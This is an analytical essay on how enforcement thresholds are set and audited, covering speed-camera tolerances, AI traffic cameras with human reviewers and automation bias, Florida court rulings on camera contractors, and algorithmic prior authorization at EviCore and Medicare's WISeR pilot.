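In 2024, the number of Chicago speed camera tickets that carried a fine fell by about 242,000, and the fines fell by $11.3 million, according to Illinois Policy's *Chicago speed cameras take $90.9 million from drivers in 2024*. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had campaigned against speed cameras, added 50 in 2025. His administration projected that they would raise revenue by $11.4 million, which is close to the 2024 drop, though that may be a coincidence.

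In *Chicago speed cameras ticket drivers every 48 seconds*, Rossi (2026) reports that revenue rose by only $4.6 million, to $64.2 million, and that tickets rose almost 26 percent. That percentage is doubtful because her counts for 2024 add up to about 520,000 tickets, whereas the earlier article from the same think tank gives 1.32 million tickets with fines for that year.

The 6 mph tolerance is still in place despite both mayors' promises. In September 2025, a working group the council set up made 16 recommendations on the speed cameras' transparency, effectiveness and fairness, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Equity In Enforcement Working Group* (2025).

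### New Orleans lowers its tolerance without telling drivers

Starting in 2012, New Orleans ticketed drivers in its 20 mph school zones for going 26 mph or faster. On February 4, 2019, the city lowered that threshold to 24 mph, and elsewhere it cut the tolerance from 10 mph to 8. It did not tell the public, although city officials and the camera contractor had recommended a publicity campaign. The Lens' *Cantrell unrepentant over unannounced traffic camera changes* reports that 41,000 drivers got tickets for going 24 or 25 mph in the first two months, and that these tickets were worth about $1.1 million to the city.

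Cantrell said the reason was safety. Before the change, her administration had estimated that it would bring in $5.5 million to $7.5 million a year on top of an expected $25 million, but it had no new safety study. Her deputy, Gilbert Montaño, relied on national research and a 2017 local study, which found 21 percent fewer crashes than expected at 59 camera sites. Cantrell had said in 2017 that the local study didn't convince her.

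Jeff Asher, a crime analyst working for the council, found that injury crashes in school zones during school hours rose from 9 to 15 after the city added cameras in 2017. Counts this small can change by chance, and they reflect the period after the cameras were added, of which only the last few weeks came after the tolerance changed. They do show that there was little room for improvement, and Asher found no deaths in these zones during school hours since at least 2014.

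A month before the change, Cantrell's administration switched off 20 of the 31 red-light cameras outside school zones, according to the City of New Orleans' *Red Light Cameras Deactivated* (2019), giving up an expected $4 million that year. This supports Cantrell, because a mayor who cared only about revenue would have left the cameras on. However, the lower tolerance would more than replace the money, and drivers knew only about the shutoff.

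The city later stopped issuing speeding tickets by camera after a new state law restricted the cameras to school zones that met strict conditions.

### New South Wales removes its warning signs and puts them back

In New South Wales, Australia, the main change was to the warning drivers got. Signs used to stand 250 and 50 meters before each mobile speed camera and 50 meters after it. In November 2020 the state removed the signs and the bright markings on the camera vehicles, and increased the cameras' hours, according to *NSW reverses mobile speed camera warning sign removal* from the motoring organization NRMA. CarAdvice's *Warning signs return to mobile speed cameras in NSW after public backlash* reports that the state also lowered the speed at which the cameras issued tickets.

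The government argued that drivers who can see a camera slow down only there, and it wanted them to slow down everywhere. It cited research suggesting that removing the warning signs would save 34 to 43 lives a year. According to carsales, the cameras caught about 2,300 drivers in June 2020 and roughly ten times as many a year later. NRMA's *Warning signs set to return as NSW Government backflips* reported that revenue from speeding fines reached A$75 million in a year, including A$47 million from low-range offenses.

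Road deaths rose from 262 in the year to October 2021 to 308 in the following year, and CarAdvice called the policy a failure on that basis. But the signs were already gone for nearly all of the first year, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of removing them. The two totals differ by 46 under the same basic policy, so a saving of 34 to 43 lives would be hard to detect in a single year's total.

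All the signs were back by late April 2023, under a new government. Fines fell from 55,387 in May and June 2022 to about 6,650 in the same months of 2023, a drop of 88 percent, according to the NSW Government's *Fines plummet on return of warning signs for mobile speed cameras*. Its figures imply that the cameras also checked about a third fewer vehicles, but fines per vehicle still fell by 81 percent. The roads minister, John Graham, presented the fall in revenue as proof that signs make roads safer "at those locations". He gave no crash figures, and his evidence is compatible with the old government's view that drivers speed up again afterwards.

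### Five tests of motive

| Test | Chicago | New Orleans | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government announce the change? | Yes, with two months of warnings | No | It defended the change publicly, but opponents say it consulted nobody |
| Did it set a safety target beforehand? | Apparently not, only a general aim | No | It gave a forecast of lives saved |
| Did the change appear first in a budget? | Yes | A revenue study came first | No clear evidence |
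| Do cameras stay where crashes have fallen? | Partly, the city moved 16 after the crash study | Not shown | Hard to apply to mobile cameras |
| Does falling revenue count as success? | Sometimes | Apparently not | Yes, for the government that restored the signs |

Announcing a change matters because a secretly lowered threshold can't slow anyone down until the first tickets arrive in the mail. Cantrell could have announced stricter enforcement without publishing the number, which she argued would tell drivers how far they could break the law. The hidden cameras in New South Wales were different because they were part of a publicly known plan to make drivers careful everywhere.

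A safety target is the most useful of the five tests because other people can check the result. The New South Wales forecast meets this test as a statement of purpose, but deaths across the state varied too much for anyone to check the forecast quickly. Injury crashes or measured speeds on roads without cameras would have been better.

Any change that brings in money will eventually appear in a budget, so the order of events matters more than the budget entry. Chicago began enforcing a lower tolerance ten months before the researchers it had hired finished their study. New Orleans calculated the revenue but took its safety evidence from elsewhere. Both cities may still have believed that slower traffic would save lives, but they analyzed the revenue more carefully than the safety benefit.

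The location test works because ticket numbers and safety benefits are only loosely related. A city seeking revenue would keep a camera that issues many tickets even if crashes had risen there, and would move one that had made drivers slow down. The City of Chicago said in January 2022 that it would not consider reducing the number of cameras, then reported moving 16 in 2023 in response to the study. WBEZ found that three of the seven cameras with the most violations that year were new. New cameras catch drivers who don't yet know about them, so crash records at the old and new sites would be better evidence of why the city moved the cameras than violation counts.

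Graham could easily welcome lower revenue because a rival government had set the budget. Chicago cited falling ticket numbers as a sign of safer driving, but its next mayor added cameras along with a projection of the revenue they would raise. The mixed results suggest Chicago wanted both safety and money. New Orleans has the weakest case for a safety motive, mainly because it kept the change secret.

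A government could make its motive much clearer by giving up the extra money. If Chicago had kept the $100 fine in 2022 and charged about $7 for the slower offenses, its fines would have totaled the same as in 2019. A $7 fine might not deter many drivers, but the city could have tested that by charging $7 at half of its cameras and $35 at the rest.

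## Checking AI cameras and the people who confirm their findings

A speed tolerance is set in miles per hour, which anyone can understand, and it stays the same until somebody changes it. An AI camera classifies a scene instead of measuring a speed. It can flag a driver holding a phone, an unfastened seat belt, a car blocking a bus lane or a rolling stop at a stop sign, and its detection threshold is a cutoff on a model's score. A technician can test a radar against a car moving at a known speed, but a driver has no way to check a score of 0.83.

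A model update can change the effect of this threshold without anyone deciding to. Suppose a system flags every image that scores 0.80 or more, and the old model gives that score to 1 percent of innocent drivers. The contractor installs a new model that finds more phones but also gives 0.80 or more to 2 percent of innocent drivers. Innocent drivers are now twice as likely to be flagged, although the threshold in the settings log is still 0.80. The deployer can catch this by running the same few thousand images, with known answers, through both models before the switch.

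Deployers usually answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will confirm every case, which gets harder as the number of cases grows. In November 2026, San Francisco approved a $55 million system of AI cameras for its buses. *SFMTA Approves $55 Million AI Camera System* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the system should help the city process up to five times as many citations. If citations rose fivefold and the number of reviewers stayed the same, each case would get a fifth of the time.

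### Queensland's phone and seat-belt cameras

Queensland, Australia, has used AI cameras to detect phone and seat-belt offenses since July 2021. The company Acusensus developed them, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives counts for every stage in 2024, and the percentages here are calculated from those counts.

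| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| AI assessments | 208.4 million | |
| Reviewed by the contractor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the state revenue office | 137,000 | 5.1% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

The AI first discards images that are unlikely to show an offense. Software crops the remaining images to protect people's privacy, and an employee of the contractor looks at each one. Two people at the revenue office then review the images the contractor forwards and decide whether to issue a fine, which the driver can contest in court. The AI can assess the same photo for both offenses, so the first row overstates the number of vehicles.

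The contractor's staff reject about 19 of every 20 images the AI flags, so they clearly don't just agree with it. The low cut-off seems deliberate: according to the audit, it lets people check more of the AI's work while its accuracy improves. But with so many innocent cases in the queue, even a small rate of human error matters. If 114,000 of the flagged images showed real offenses and the contractor's staff wrongly forwarded one in 200 of the rest, the revenue office would receive about 13,000 innocent cases. If it caught nine in ten of them, about 1,300 drivers would still get a wrongful fine, or roughly 1 percent of all fines. Having two reviewers at the revenue office helps most if the second doesn't know what the first decided.

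The counts mostly measure workload, though the audit presents them as evidence about the program's accuracy. They don't show how many fines were wrong, or how many offenses the AI missed in the 205.7 million assessments it filtered out. If one in a thousand of those assessments involved a real offense, the AI missed more offenses than the state fined.

The state's transport department audits the AI weekly to verify that its results match human assessments. It also passes the revenue office's feedback on the AI to the contractor to help refine it. This is a sensible way to correct mistakes, but it can also move the threshold. If reviewers too readily mistake dark objects for phones, a model refined on their decisions will make the same mistake, and agreement in the weekly audits will rise.

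The audit's main criticism was that the department had never done a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras. According to the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), Auditor-General Rachel Vagg told a committee that the policy requiring one had been in place for 12 months at the time of the audit. The department pointed out in its reply to the Queensland Audit Office that the cameras were older than the policy.

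Smy, writing for the website CarExpert, goes further and reports that the state may have issued fines unfairly. The audit lists inaccurate image recognition as a risk to manage, but it doesn't report any wrongful fines. Smy also reports that Queensland's revenue from all traffic fines, not only those from AI cameras, tripled to A$464.3 million in a year. An auditor looking for threshold drift would need to know how the state pays the contractor, because the same company runs the AI and employs the people who first check its findings.

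### New York tickets legally parked cars

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) mounts cameras from the start-up Hayden AI inside the windshields of its buses to catch drivers who block bus lanes. An employee of the city's transportation department is supposed to review every case before a ticket goes out. Even so, about 3,800 vehicles on two routes got tickets by mistake, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*.

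More than 870 of those vehicles were parked legally, and only their tickets were wrongful charges in the strict sense. On one route, legal parking zones interrupt the bus lane, and nobody had programmed the system to allow for them. Most of the other drivers had apparently broken the rule, but they were not supposed to be fined because both routes were still in a 60-day warning period.

Charley Territo, Hayden AI's chief growth officer, said the mistaken tickets for legally parked cars "had nothing to do with the AI or the technology" and called the problem a configuration issue (Rose, 2025, *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*). He may be right that the model correctly recognized stationary cars. If so, testing the model alone would not have revealed the mistaken tickets, so an auditor should measure the error rate of the whole system, including its maps and calendars.

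Configuration errors also tend to affect the same people repeatedly. George Han, a dermatologist, received about a dozen tickets, including three in one day. He contested them in court with little success, and the letters of apology came only after a local television station covered his case. The MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement Fines Begin Friday, May 15* (2026) lists fines that start at $50 and rise to $250 for repeat violators, so an uncorrected map error could cost a resident more each time.

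The human reviewers could not have spotted the warning-period errors from the images, because a picture doesn't show when enforcement begins. A simple date check in the software would have caught them. The parking errors are harder to excuse, since the photograph on one driver's ticket showed his car in a legal zone.

The city's transportation department declined to say how its reviewers missed these cases or how many reviewers it has. It says a person reviews each of the more than 40,000 violations that its red-light, speed and bus-lane cameras produce every day. At 20 seconds per case, this would take about 222 hours a day, or 32 people reviewing cases for seven hours each.

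Hayden AI had an $83 million contract to install and maintain more than a thousand camera systems. NBC New York doesn't report any payment per ticket, so the company probably gained nothing from the errors. The MTA said it had corrected the settings and canceled the tickets, and was refunding payments. It also credits the cameras with making buses 5 percent faster and reducing collisions by 20 percent on the routes that have them. The mistaken tickets were only about 0.7 percent of the 530,000 the program had issued since 2019, but they were concentrated on two routes, where the error rate was higher.

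### Complaints in Los Angeles and Virginia

Hayden AI also supplies the bus-lane cameras in Los Angeles, under a contract that Gov1 puts at $11 million for 100 camera systems over roughly five years, or about $2.2 million a year. The citations brought in nearly $20 million in 2025, according to Streetsblog Los Angeles (*L.A. Bus Lane Enforcement Camera Citations Generated Nearly $20 Million Last Year*, 2026), which discloses that Hayden AI is one of its advertisers. As in Chicago, the public agencies have far more to gain from extra tickets than the contractor does.

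The transit agency LA Metro and the city's transportation department split the citation fees 75/25, according to *AI Cameras Begin Ticketing Bus Lane Violators in Additional L.A. County Cities*, a blog post by the security company Arcadian AI. If that is right, the department whose officers confirm the tickets gets part of the money.

*LA Bus Lane Camera Ticket* (Song, 2026) reports that drivers complained in November 2026 of $293 tickets for stopping briefly to turn or enter a parking lot. In *LA couple fights $293 AI bus lane ticket*, Silva (2026) describes a couple contesting a ticket with dashcam video that they say shows them turning into a garage. These are only the drivers' accounts, but such a mistake is plausible because a car waiting to turn can look parked in images from a passing bus.

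LA Metro's *Program Seeks to Optimize Transit Systems, Relieve Traffic Congestion* describes one camera that records the car in the lane and another that records its license plate. A city traffic officer then verifies the evidence. If the recording lasts only a few seconds, the officer may be no better than the AI at telling a waiting car from a parked one.

In New York, by contrast, the MTA describes violations as captured by cameras on multiple buses. If a second bus must record the same car in the same place some minutes later, a driver who was only turning won't be ticketed, but neither will one who blocks the lane for a minute. The time a car must stay in place is therefore also a detection threshold, and a deployer could publish it as a number of seconds.

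Los Angeles could test this. It is adding cameras to its local DASH buses, and *LADOT to Begin Camera Enforcement of Bus Lanes, Stops Monday* (2026) reports that drivers would get only warnings for the first 60 days. *L.A. Plans to Add Bus Lane/Stop Enforcement Cameras on DASH Buses* (Linton, 2026) reports that a pilot of the same length found 3,400 potential violations, about four an hour. The city could review all the available video for a few hundred of the warnings and count how many of the cars were waiting to turn.

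There is less evidence from Virginia. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets local governments use AI cameras at stop signs and crosswalks. In *Virginia's New AI Traffic Cameras Are Already Frustrating Local Residents*, Hawkins (2026) describes a driver who received several tickets and wrote a statement to the company, which removed three of them. But the article appeared on June 30, before the law took effect, so her tickets may have come from another kind of camera.

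Obvio, which makes the stop-sign cameras, said that law enforcement must approve each citation before it goes out, but did not explain how they do so. If Obvio was the company that removed the three tickets, it is worth asking whether the police who approved them ever learned of the mistakes.

### How much sorting a contractor may do

In two cases about red-light cameras run by American Traffic Solutions, Florida's courts examined how much an officer's approval matters. Florida law allows a city's agent to "review" camera images but lets only officers issue citations.

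In *City of Hollywood v. Eric Arem* (2014), Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal of Arem's traffic camera citation because the city had unlawfully handed over its police power to the camera company. The city's contract had the company make the "initial determination" that an image was good enough to prove a violation. If the company decided it was not, no officer reviewed it. Otherwise, an officer looked at the image and clicked "Accept", and the company's computers completed the remaining steps. The court found that the officer "merely acquiesces in the vendor's decision".

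In the second case, Luis Torres Jimenez challenged a ticket from the city of Aventura for turning right where a sign forbade turns on red. Aventura's contract once had the same wording as Hollywood's, but the city replaced it in 2010. After that, the company could hold back only images that "clearly fail" to show a violation, and it had to follow the city's business rules. The company had drafted most of the options in those rules. For example, it offered the stop line, the extended curb line, the crosswalk, or whichever the tires would reach first as the line that a car must not cross on red, and the city chose the stop line.

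Florida's Third District Court of Appeal's *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* (2016) upheld this arrangement because it met four conditions:

- the contract, the business rules and actual practice left the company almost no discretion
- every close call went to the police
- an officer made the actual decision
- that officer gave each case a full professional review and was identifiable as the person responsible for it

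In 2018 the Florida Supreme Court agreed that the program was lawful and disapproved the *Arem* decision to the extent that it conflicted. Its test was looser than the four conditions, allowing a contractor to sort images under the city's written guidelines for any purpose except deciding whether there is probable cause for a citation. Three justices thought the details of the city's relationship with its contractor mattered even less, as long as only officers issued citations.

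The judges had some evidence that the officers' review was real. Each month the company forwarded about 5,000 images and held back about 3,000, and the police approved only 65 to 70 percent of those they received. But the officers could have rejected many poor images and still missed a systematic error, so the approval rate doesn't show that the 3,250 to 3,500 cases they approved each month were correct.

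A police sergeant testified that the city would be overwhelmed if it had to review every image. At two minutes each, reviewing the 3,000 images withheld each month would take 100 hours, less than one full-time job. But sending them to the police would mainly help find missed violations, like those New York's speed-camera contractor discarded.

A later ruling makes it harder for drivers to challenge gradual changes to the business rules. A driver named Stein argued that differences between cities' rules violated the requirement that traffic law be uniform across the state. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal (2020) rejected this argument because the rules are instructions to a contractor and "do not define traffic violations". By that reasoning, a city could loosen its rules and issue more tickets, and drivers could not challenge the change on grounds of uniformity.

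Neither *Arem* nor *Jimenez* involved an AI score, and the Aventura test does not fit one well. A fixed cut-off leaves the contractor's staff no discretion, but nobody can read a model's criteria the way they can read a rule about the stop line. The condition about close calls fits better, and would require a cut-off low enough for doubtful images to reach an officer, as Queensland's seems to be.

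### Whether reviewers really overrule the AI

People who check a machine's output may accept it too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Rejection rates are a poor measure of this bias because they depend on how many weak cases reach the reviewers. Queensland's contractor rejects 95 percent of the images it receives, the state's revenue office rejects about 17 percent, and Aventura's police reject 30 to 35 percent, but each group receives a different mix of cases. If 99 of every 100 drivers flagged are innocent, a reviewer who rejects 95 of the cases still wrongly confirms at least four.

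A change in the rejection rate is more informative. Suppose a model update doubled the number of images flagged in Queensland to 5.4 million a year, while drivers behaved as before. Most of the extra images would be weak evidence, so the share that the contractor forwards should drop from 5 percent to perhaps 3. If it stayed at 5 percent, reviewers would most likely be following the AI.

A deployer can also measure automation bias directly with an experiment. It shows reviewers images known to show no offense, randomly assigning some reviewers to see the AI's flag and others to see the images without it. If reviewers wrongly accept 2 percent of the unflagged images and 6 percent of the flagged ones, the flag accounts for two-thirds of the errors on flagged images. The test should also include real offenses, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. The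 same design would work for clinicians who review AI-scored requests for treatment.

### Figures to demand from a deployer

The first figure to ask for is the time each reviewer spends on each case. The deployer should give the full range of times for each person, because an average can hide a reviewer who rushes. Where the evidence includes a video, its length sets a minimum for the review time. Aventura's officers had a twelve-second clip for each case, so an officer who approved a case in four seconds can't have watched the whole clip at normal speed.

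The second is each reviewer's rejection rate. If the deployer assigns cases at random, reviewers should have similar rates. With 1,000 cases each and an average of 30 percent, chance alone would put most reviewers between about 27 and 33 percent. A reviewer who rejects only 15 percent is almost certainly applying a different standard. The deployer should also break the rates down by model version and by location, because a map error like New York's would show up as a cluster of tickets on one block.

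The most useful figure is the share of known-innocent cases planted in the queue that reviewers accept. If reviewers see 300 and accept none, the deployer can be about 95 percent confident that their true error rate on such cases is below 1 percent. That may be good enough for a small program. In the Queensland example, an error rate of half a percent sent 13,000 innocent cases to the next stage, so a program of that size should aim for less than 0.1 percent. To show that, reviewers would need to make no errors on about 3,000 planted cases, or around one for every 900 cases the contractor's staff already review.

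The false violations planted to test reviewers must resemble the AI's real mistakes, such as flagging a driver holding a wallet, a car waiting to turn or a car in a legal parking zone. A photograph of an empty road would be too obvious to be a useful test. Reviewers should not be able to tell which cases are planted, and the software must stop any planted case from becoming a fine. When a reviewer approves a planted case, the deployer should recheck a sample of that person's recent approvals. If other reviewers approve the same case, the deployer should also look for a fault in the instructions or evidence they all share.

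## Checking AI scores in health insurance, benefits and advertising

A police officer who doubts a phone-detection camera's finding can check the photograph. An insurer's AI may score how likely a treatment request is to deserve approval, but two good doctors can read the same file and disagree. This makes a wrongful refusal harder to define than a wrongful ticket. The financial gain also comes from spending less on treatment rather than from collecting fines.

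### EviCore's "dial"

Many American insurers pay for expensive procedures only if the doctor asks permission first, which is known as prior authorization. More than 100 of them hand some of these decisions to EviCore, a subsidiary of the insurer Cigna that covers about 100 million people. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum investigated EviCore and described an algorithm that some insiders call "the dial". The algorithm screens each request first and can approve it but not deny it. EviCore's nurses and doctors review the rest, and only a doctor can issue a final denial.

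Five former employees said that EviCore could adjust how many requests went to review. The algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval, such as 75 or 95 percent, and the company chooses the score below which a person must look. One former executive said of adjusting this cut-off, "That's the game we would play." A cut-off of 95 percent sends more requests to review than one of 75 percent, and more reviews produce more denials.

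Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, of which 600 score 95 percent or more, 250 score between 75 and 95, and 150 score below 75. Reviewers refuse 40 percent of the lowest group and 12 percent of the middle group.

| Cut-off | Sent to review | Refused | Share of all requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 150 | 60 | 6% |
| 95% | 400 | 90 | 9% |

Refusals rise by half, although the medical guidelines are the same and the reviewers are no stricter. If the reviewers are accurate, the 30 extra refusals are correct and the lower cut-off was letting unnecessary procedures through, but if they are rushed, some of the 30 patients needed the treatment.

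There is some evidence that reviewers are rushed. Gail Miller, a maternal-fetal medicine specialist who joined EviCore in 2018 and quit after nine months, said her supervisor required her to decide at least 15 cases an hour. She often reviewed requests from outside her specialty. At 15 cases an hour, one doctor would need about 17 hours for the 250 extra reviews in the example. If the 30 refused procedures cost $2,000 each, refusing them would save the insurer $60,000, so the savings can easily exceed the cost of the extra reviews.

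The most serious allegation, made by several former employees, is that EviCore adjusted its algorithm's cut-off, without telling clients, when the algorithm was not producing enough savings to justify the company's contracts. That would be threshold drift, since a patient's need for a scan doesn't depend on how a contract is performing. When doctors or employers complained about high refusal rates, insurers could also ask EviCore to approve more requests, and it would. This was a reasonable correction if the complaints had exposed mistakes, but if it merely satisfied an important client, patients whose employers complained less were left with the stricter setting.

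### What a refusal is worth to EviCore

Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate. Under its more lucrative "risk contracts", EviCore takes on the cost of the claims. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans and EviCore brings the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or splits it with the insurer. Refusing a $2,000 scan could be worth $2,000 to EviCore, or $1,000 if the savings are split equally, compared with $200 for a contractor that gets 10 percent of the savings. EviCore also loses money if costs exceed the target, which strengthens its incentive to refuse scans.

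A company with a risk contract also earns more when doctors make fewer requests. Records from Vermont's Medicaid program, which used EviCore for years, show that requests for radiology scans fell by 16 percent and cardiology requests by 38 percent in a little more than a year. An EviCore executive called this the "sentinel effect", meaning that doctors make fewer inappropriate requests when they know somebody is checking. Doctors say they give up on legitimate requests because fighting the company takes too much effort. Under either explanation, an auditor who looks only at the refusal rate will miss much of the company's effect.

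EviCore turned down almost 20 percent of requests in Arkansas, in full or in part, from 2021 on. ProPublica compares this with about 7 percent in 2022 for Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the federal Medicare program. The comparison is weak because EviCore specializes in costly procedures, which insurers have more reason to question. A better comparison would use refusal rates for the same procedure under EviCore's two kinds of contract. If EviCore refused 12 percent of knee scans under a flat rate and 18 percent under risk contracts, for similar patients, the way it is paid would be the likely explanation.

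Cigna replied that EviCore uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care". This and the former employees' account can both be true, because an algorithm that only approves requests still determines which ones go to a reviewer. Cigna also said that the reviewers work separately from the teams that develop the algorithms and deal with clients. That protects reviewers from pressure over particular cases, but the allegation is about the people who set the cut-off.

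The company said that most denials happen because doctors leave out necessary information. A documentation rule can also work as a threshold. Carelon, EviCore's largest competitor, settled a lawsuit for $13 million in 2022. The plaintiffs alleged that Carelon had set its fax machines to receive only 5 to 10 pages and then refused longer requests for insufficient documentation. Carelon denied the allegations and admitted no fault.

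Almost everyone who spoke to ProPublica did so anonymously because they still work in the industry. Five people described the same control, which is much better evidence than one person's account, but the public figures from Vermont and Arkansas show only results. In Vermont, refusal rates for cardiac imaging varied from 6.1 percent in one three-month period to almost 15 percent in another. A change in either the cut-off or the mix of requests could cause that. A dated log of EviCore's settings would show whether refusal rates changed after the settings did.

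Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that arbitrarily changing the number of manual reviews did not appear to violate any standards. He was more concerned about contracts that reward lower spending, because the law requires an objective evaluation of each request. Connecticut's insurance department fined EviCore $16,000 for more than 77 violations in 196 files, a trivial amount for a company of its size.

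The case of Little John Cupp, a 61-year-old former welder in Ohio, shows how hard it can be to judge whether a refusal was wrong. EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheterization for him, which typically costs about $3,500. It later approved a stress test that costs about $315, and he died of cardiac arrest the day after taking it. Of four cardiology experts who reviewed the case, three thought the catheterization was appropriate and one would have chosen the stress test. An auditor could give a panel like this a sample of refusals and count those that nearly all its members would reverse. Cupp's case would have been borderline, which suggests that such a count would be conservative.

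### How WISeR pays its contractors

Original Medicare, the government-run part of the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, has mostly paid for treatment without requiring permission first. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The pilot launched in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and initially covered 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste, such as spinal steroid injections. One technology company handles each state, and the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

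A doctor can ask the contractor for approval in advance or treat the patient and let the contractor review the bill. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out what the contractor earns when it refuses an advance request:

payment = B × (1 − d) × 0.25 × m

B is the benchmark, the average amount Medicare spends when a patient in that area has the procedure. The discount, d, is the share of claims for the procedure that Medicare refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. It keeps the contractor from being paid for savings that predate the pilot. The contractor gets 25 percent of what remains, although the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had earlier put the share at up to 20 percent. The last factor, m, depends on a quality score that covers the accuracy and speed of decisions.

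With a benchmark of $2,000 and a discount of 10 percent, the payment works out as follows.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment for one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $450.00 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $427.50 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $405.00 |

A contractor with the worst possible quality score therefore loses $45 per refusal and could make up the loss by refusing 11 percent more requests. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS may also withhold payment from a contractor or remove it from the program for poor performance. These sanctions are stronger but discretionary, whereas the payment for a refusal is automatic.

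An approval earns the reviewer nothing, which gives it a financial incentive to refuse. Medicare pays its ordinary claims contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they do not have this incentive.

The contractor loses its payment if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets approval, or if a later appeal succeeds. It must also handle every resubmission at its own expense, which CMS argues will encourage accurate decisions the first time. But if a wrongful refusal earns $450 when it stands and adds $50 in handling costs, it is profitable on average unless the chance of reversal is above about 89 percent. The contractor faces no fixed penalty beyond the lost payment, so it risks little by refusing a doubtful request.

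Appeals help less than they seem to, because a patient can't appeal the advance decision itself. The doctor has to perform the procedure, submit a bill that Medicare will deny, and then appeal the denial. If the patient never gets the treatment, there is no denied bill to appeal, so the contractor keeps its payment unless the doctor resubmits.

A clinician must review every refusal before the contractor issues it, but the clinician works with the contractor. The guide also lets contractors refuse a request because of technical errors or insufficient information. Its conditions for payment do not clearly exclude such refusals, though CMS's shorter account says contractors earn money on requests that don't meet Medicare's coverage criteria. An auditor should find out whether CMS pays contractors for these refusals in practice, because a request can be missing a page whether or not the patient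 needs an injection.

The rules for exempting reliable doctors give contractors another incentive to refuse requests. A doctor who submits at least 10 requests in an assessment period and gets at least 90 percent of them approved can skip the reviews. CMS sensibly lets contractors lower the 90 percent requirement but not raise it. However, contractors earn nothing from exempt doctors, and their decisions determine who qualifies. If a doctor submits exactly 10 requests, two refusals are enough to keep the reviews going for another period.

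### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. In September, EFF released about 1,000 pages, which show that two contractors alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

By contrast, PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health approved about 62 percent of requests in Texas on first submission and 84 percent after a physician's review. If both figures cover the same requests, 38 of every 100 were not approved at first, and physicians then approved 22 of those 38, or about 58 percent. These physicians were evidently not just agreeing with the AI. The figures don't show how many of the remaining 16 refusals were correct.

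Refusal rates for the other contractors are harder to find. When asked about refusals, Humata Health in Oklahoma and Cohere both said CMS holds the data, according to Think Global Health's *AI Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*. Since the contractors' income depends on refusals, CMS should publish the refusal rate for each contractor and each procedure every quarter, and the share of refusals overturned.

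On October 27, EFF published more than 800 further pages, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced. They include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters:

- Genzeon in New Jersey had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three.
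- Zyter in Arizona had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
- Innovaccer in Ohio missed the extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold its pay.
- Virtix had sent blank or incomplete decision letters, and CMS also cited "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether it was following the program's guidance.

Genzeon took responsibility for its backlog and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others and that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical reviews. The release includes no written reply from Virtix or Innovaccer.

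### A rushed start or a biased threshold

Most of this evidence points to a rushed start. CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and said it would approve every request automatically until the system was ready. If it did, it made none of the decisions that could earn it money, so Ohio's early problems are a poor example of profit-seeking.

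| Evidence | Rushed start | Threshold biased toward refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Waits of up to 83 days | Likely explanation | Unlikely, since delay alone earns nothing |
| Automatic approvals in Ohio | Innovaccer's stated reason | Points the other way |
| Blank decision letters | Likely explanation | Little evidence either way |
| Virtix refused most requests | Possible, if documents went missing | Possible |
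| CMS questioned Virtix's denial patterns | Possible | The most direct sign so far |
| Pay only for refusals | Irrelevant | Shows a motive, not a changed setting |

Delays still harm patients. In a survey of 16 Washington hospitals, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks. But a contractor that wanted to profit from refusals would have good reason to issue them promptly.

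Virtix is the contractor to examine first. OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026) reports that some Washington doctors doubt a trained physician is reviewing the refusals, because a physician "would never make some of the denials". The doctors are inferring this from the results, and they have an interest in getting paid. The article also describes a problem with Virtix's portal that could be a more innocent explanation for at least some refusals. The portal was built for individual users, so if a hospital employee called in sick, colleagues could not follow up on that person's claim, which could easily then be refused for missing information.

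The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office quotes a complaint that Medicare was suddenly refusing, without explanation, care that doctors had delivered for years. This is less disturbing in WISeR than it would be in most programs, because WISeR exists to question routine care that may do little good. Abe Sutton, who heads the part of CMS that tests such programs, acknowledged that "the percentage of providers committing waste, fraud, and abuse is small", according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. Given that, a contractor that refuses more than half of all requests needs a good explanation. Sutton's remark doesn't show that most refusals are wrong, though, because an honest doctor can still order an injection that doesn't help.

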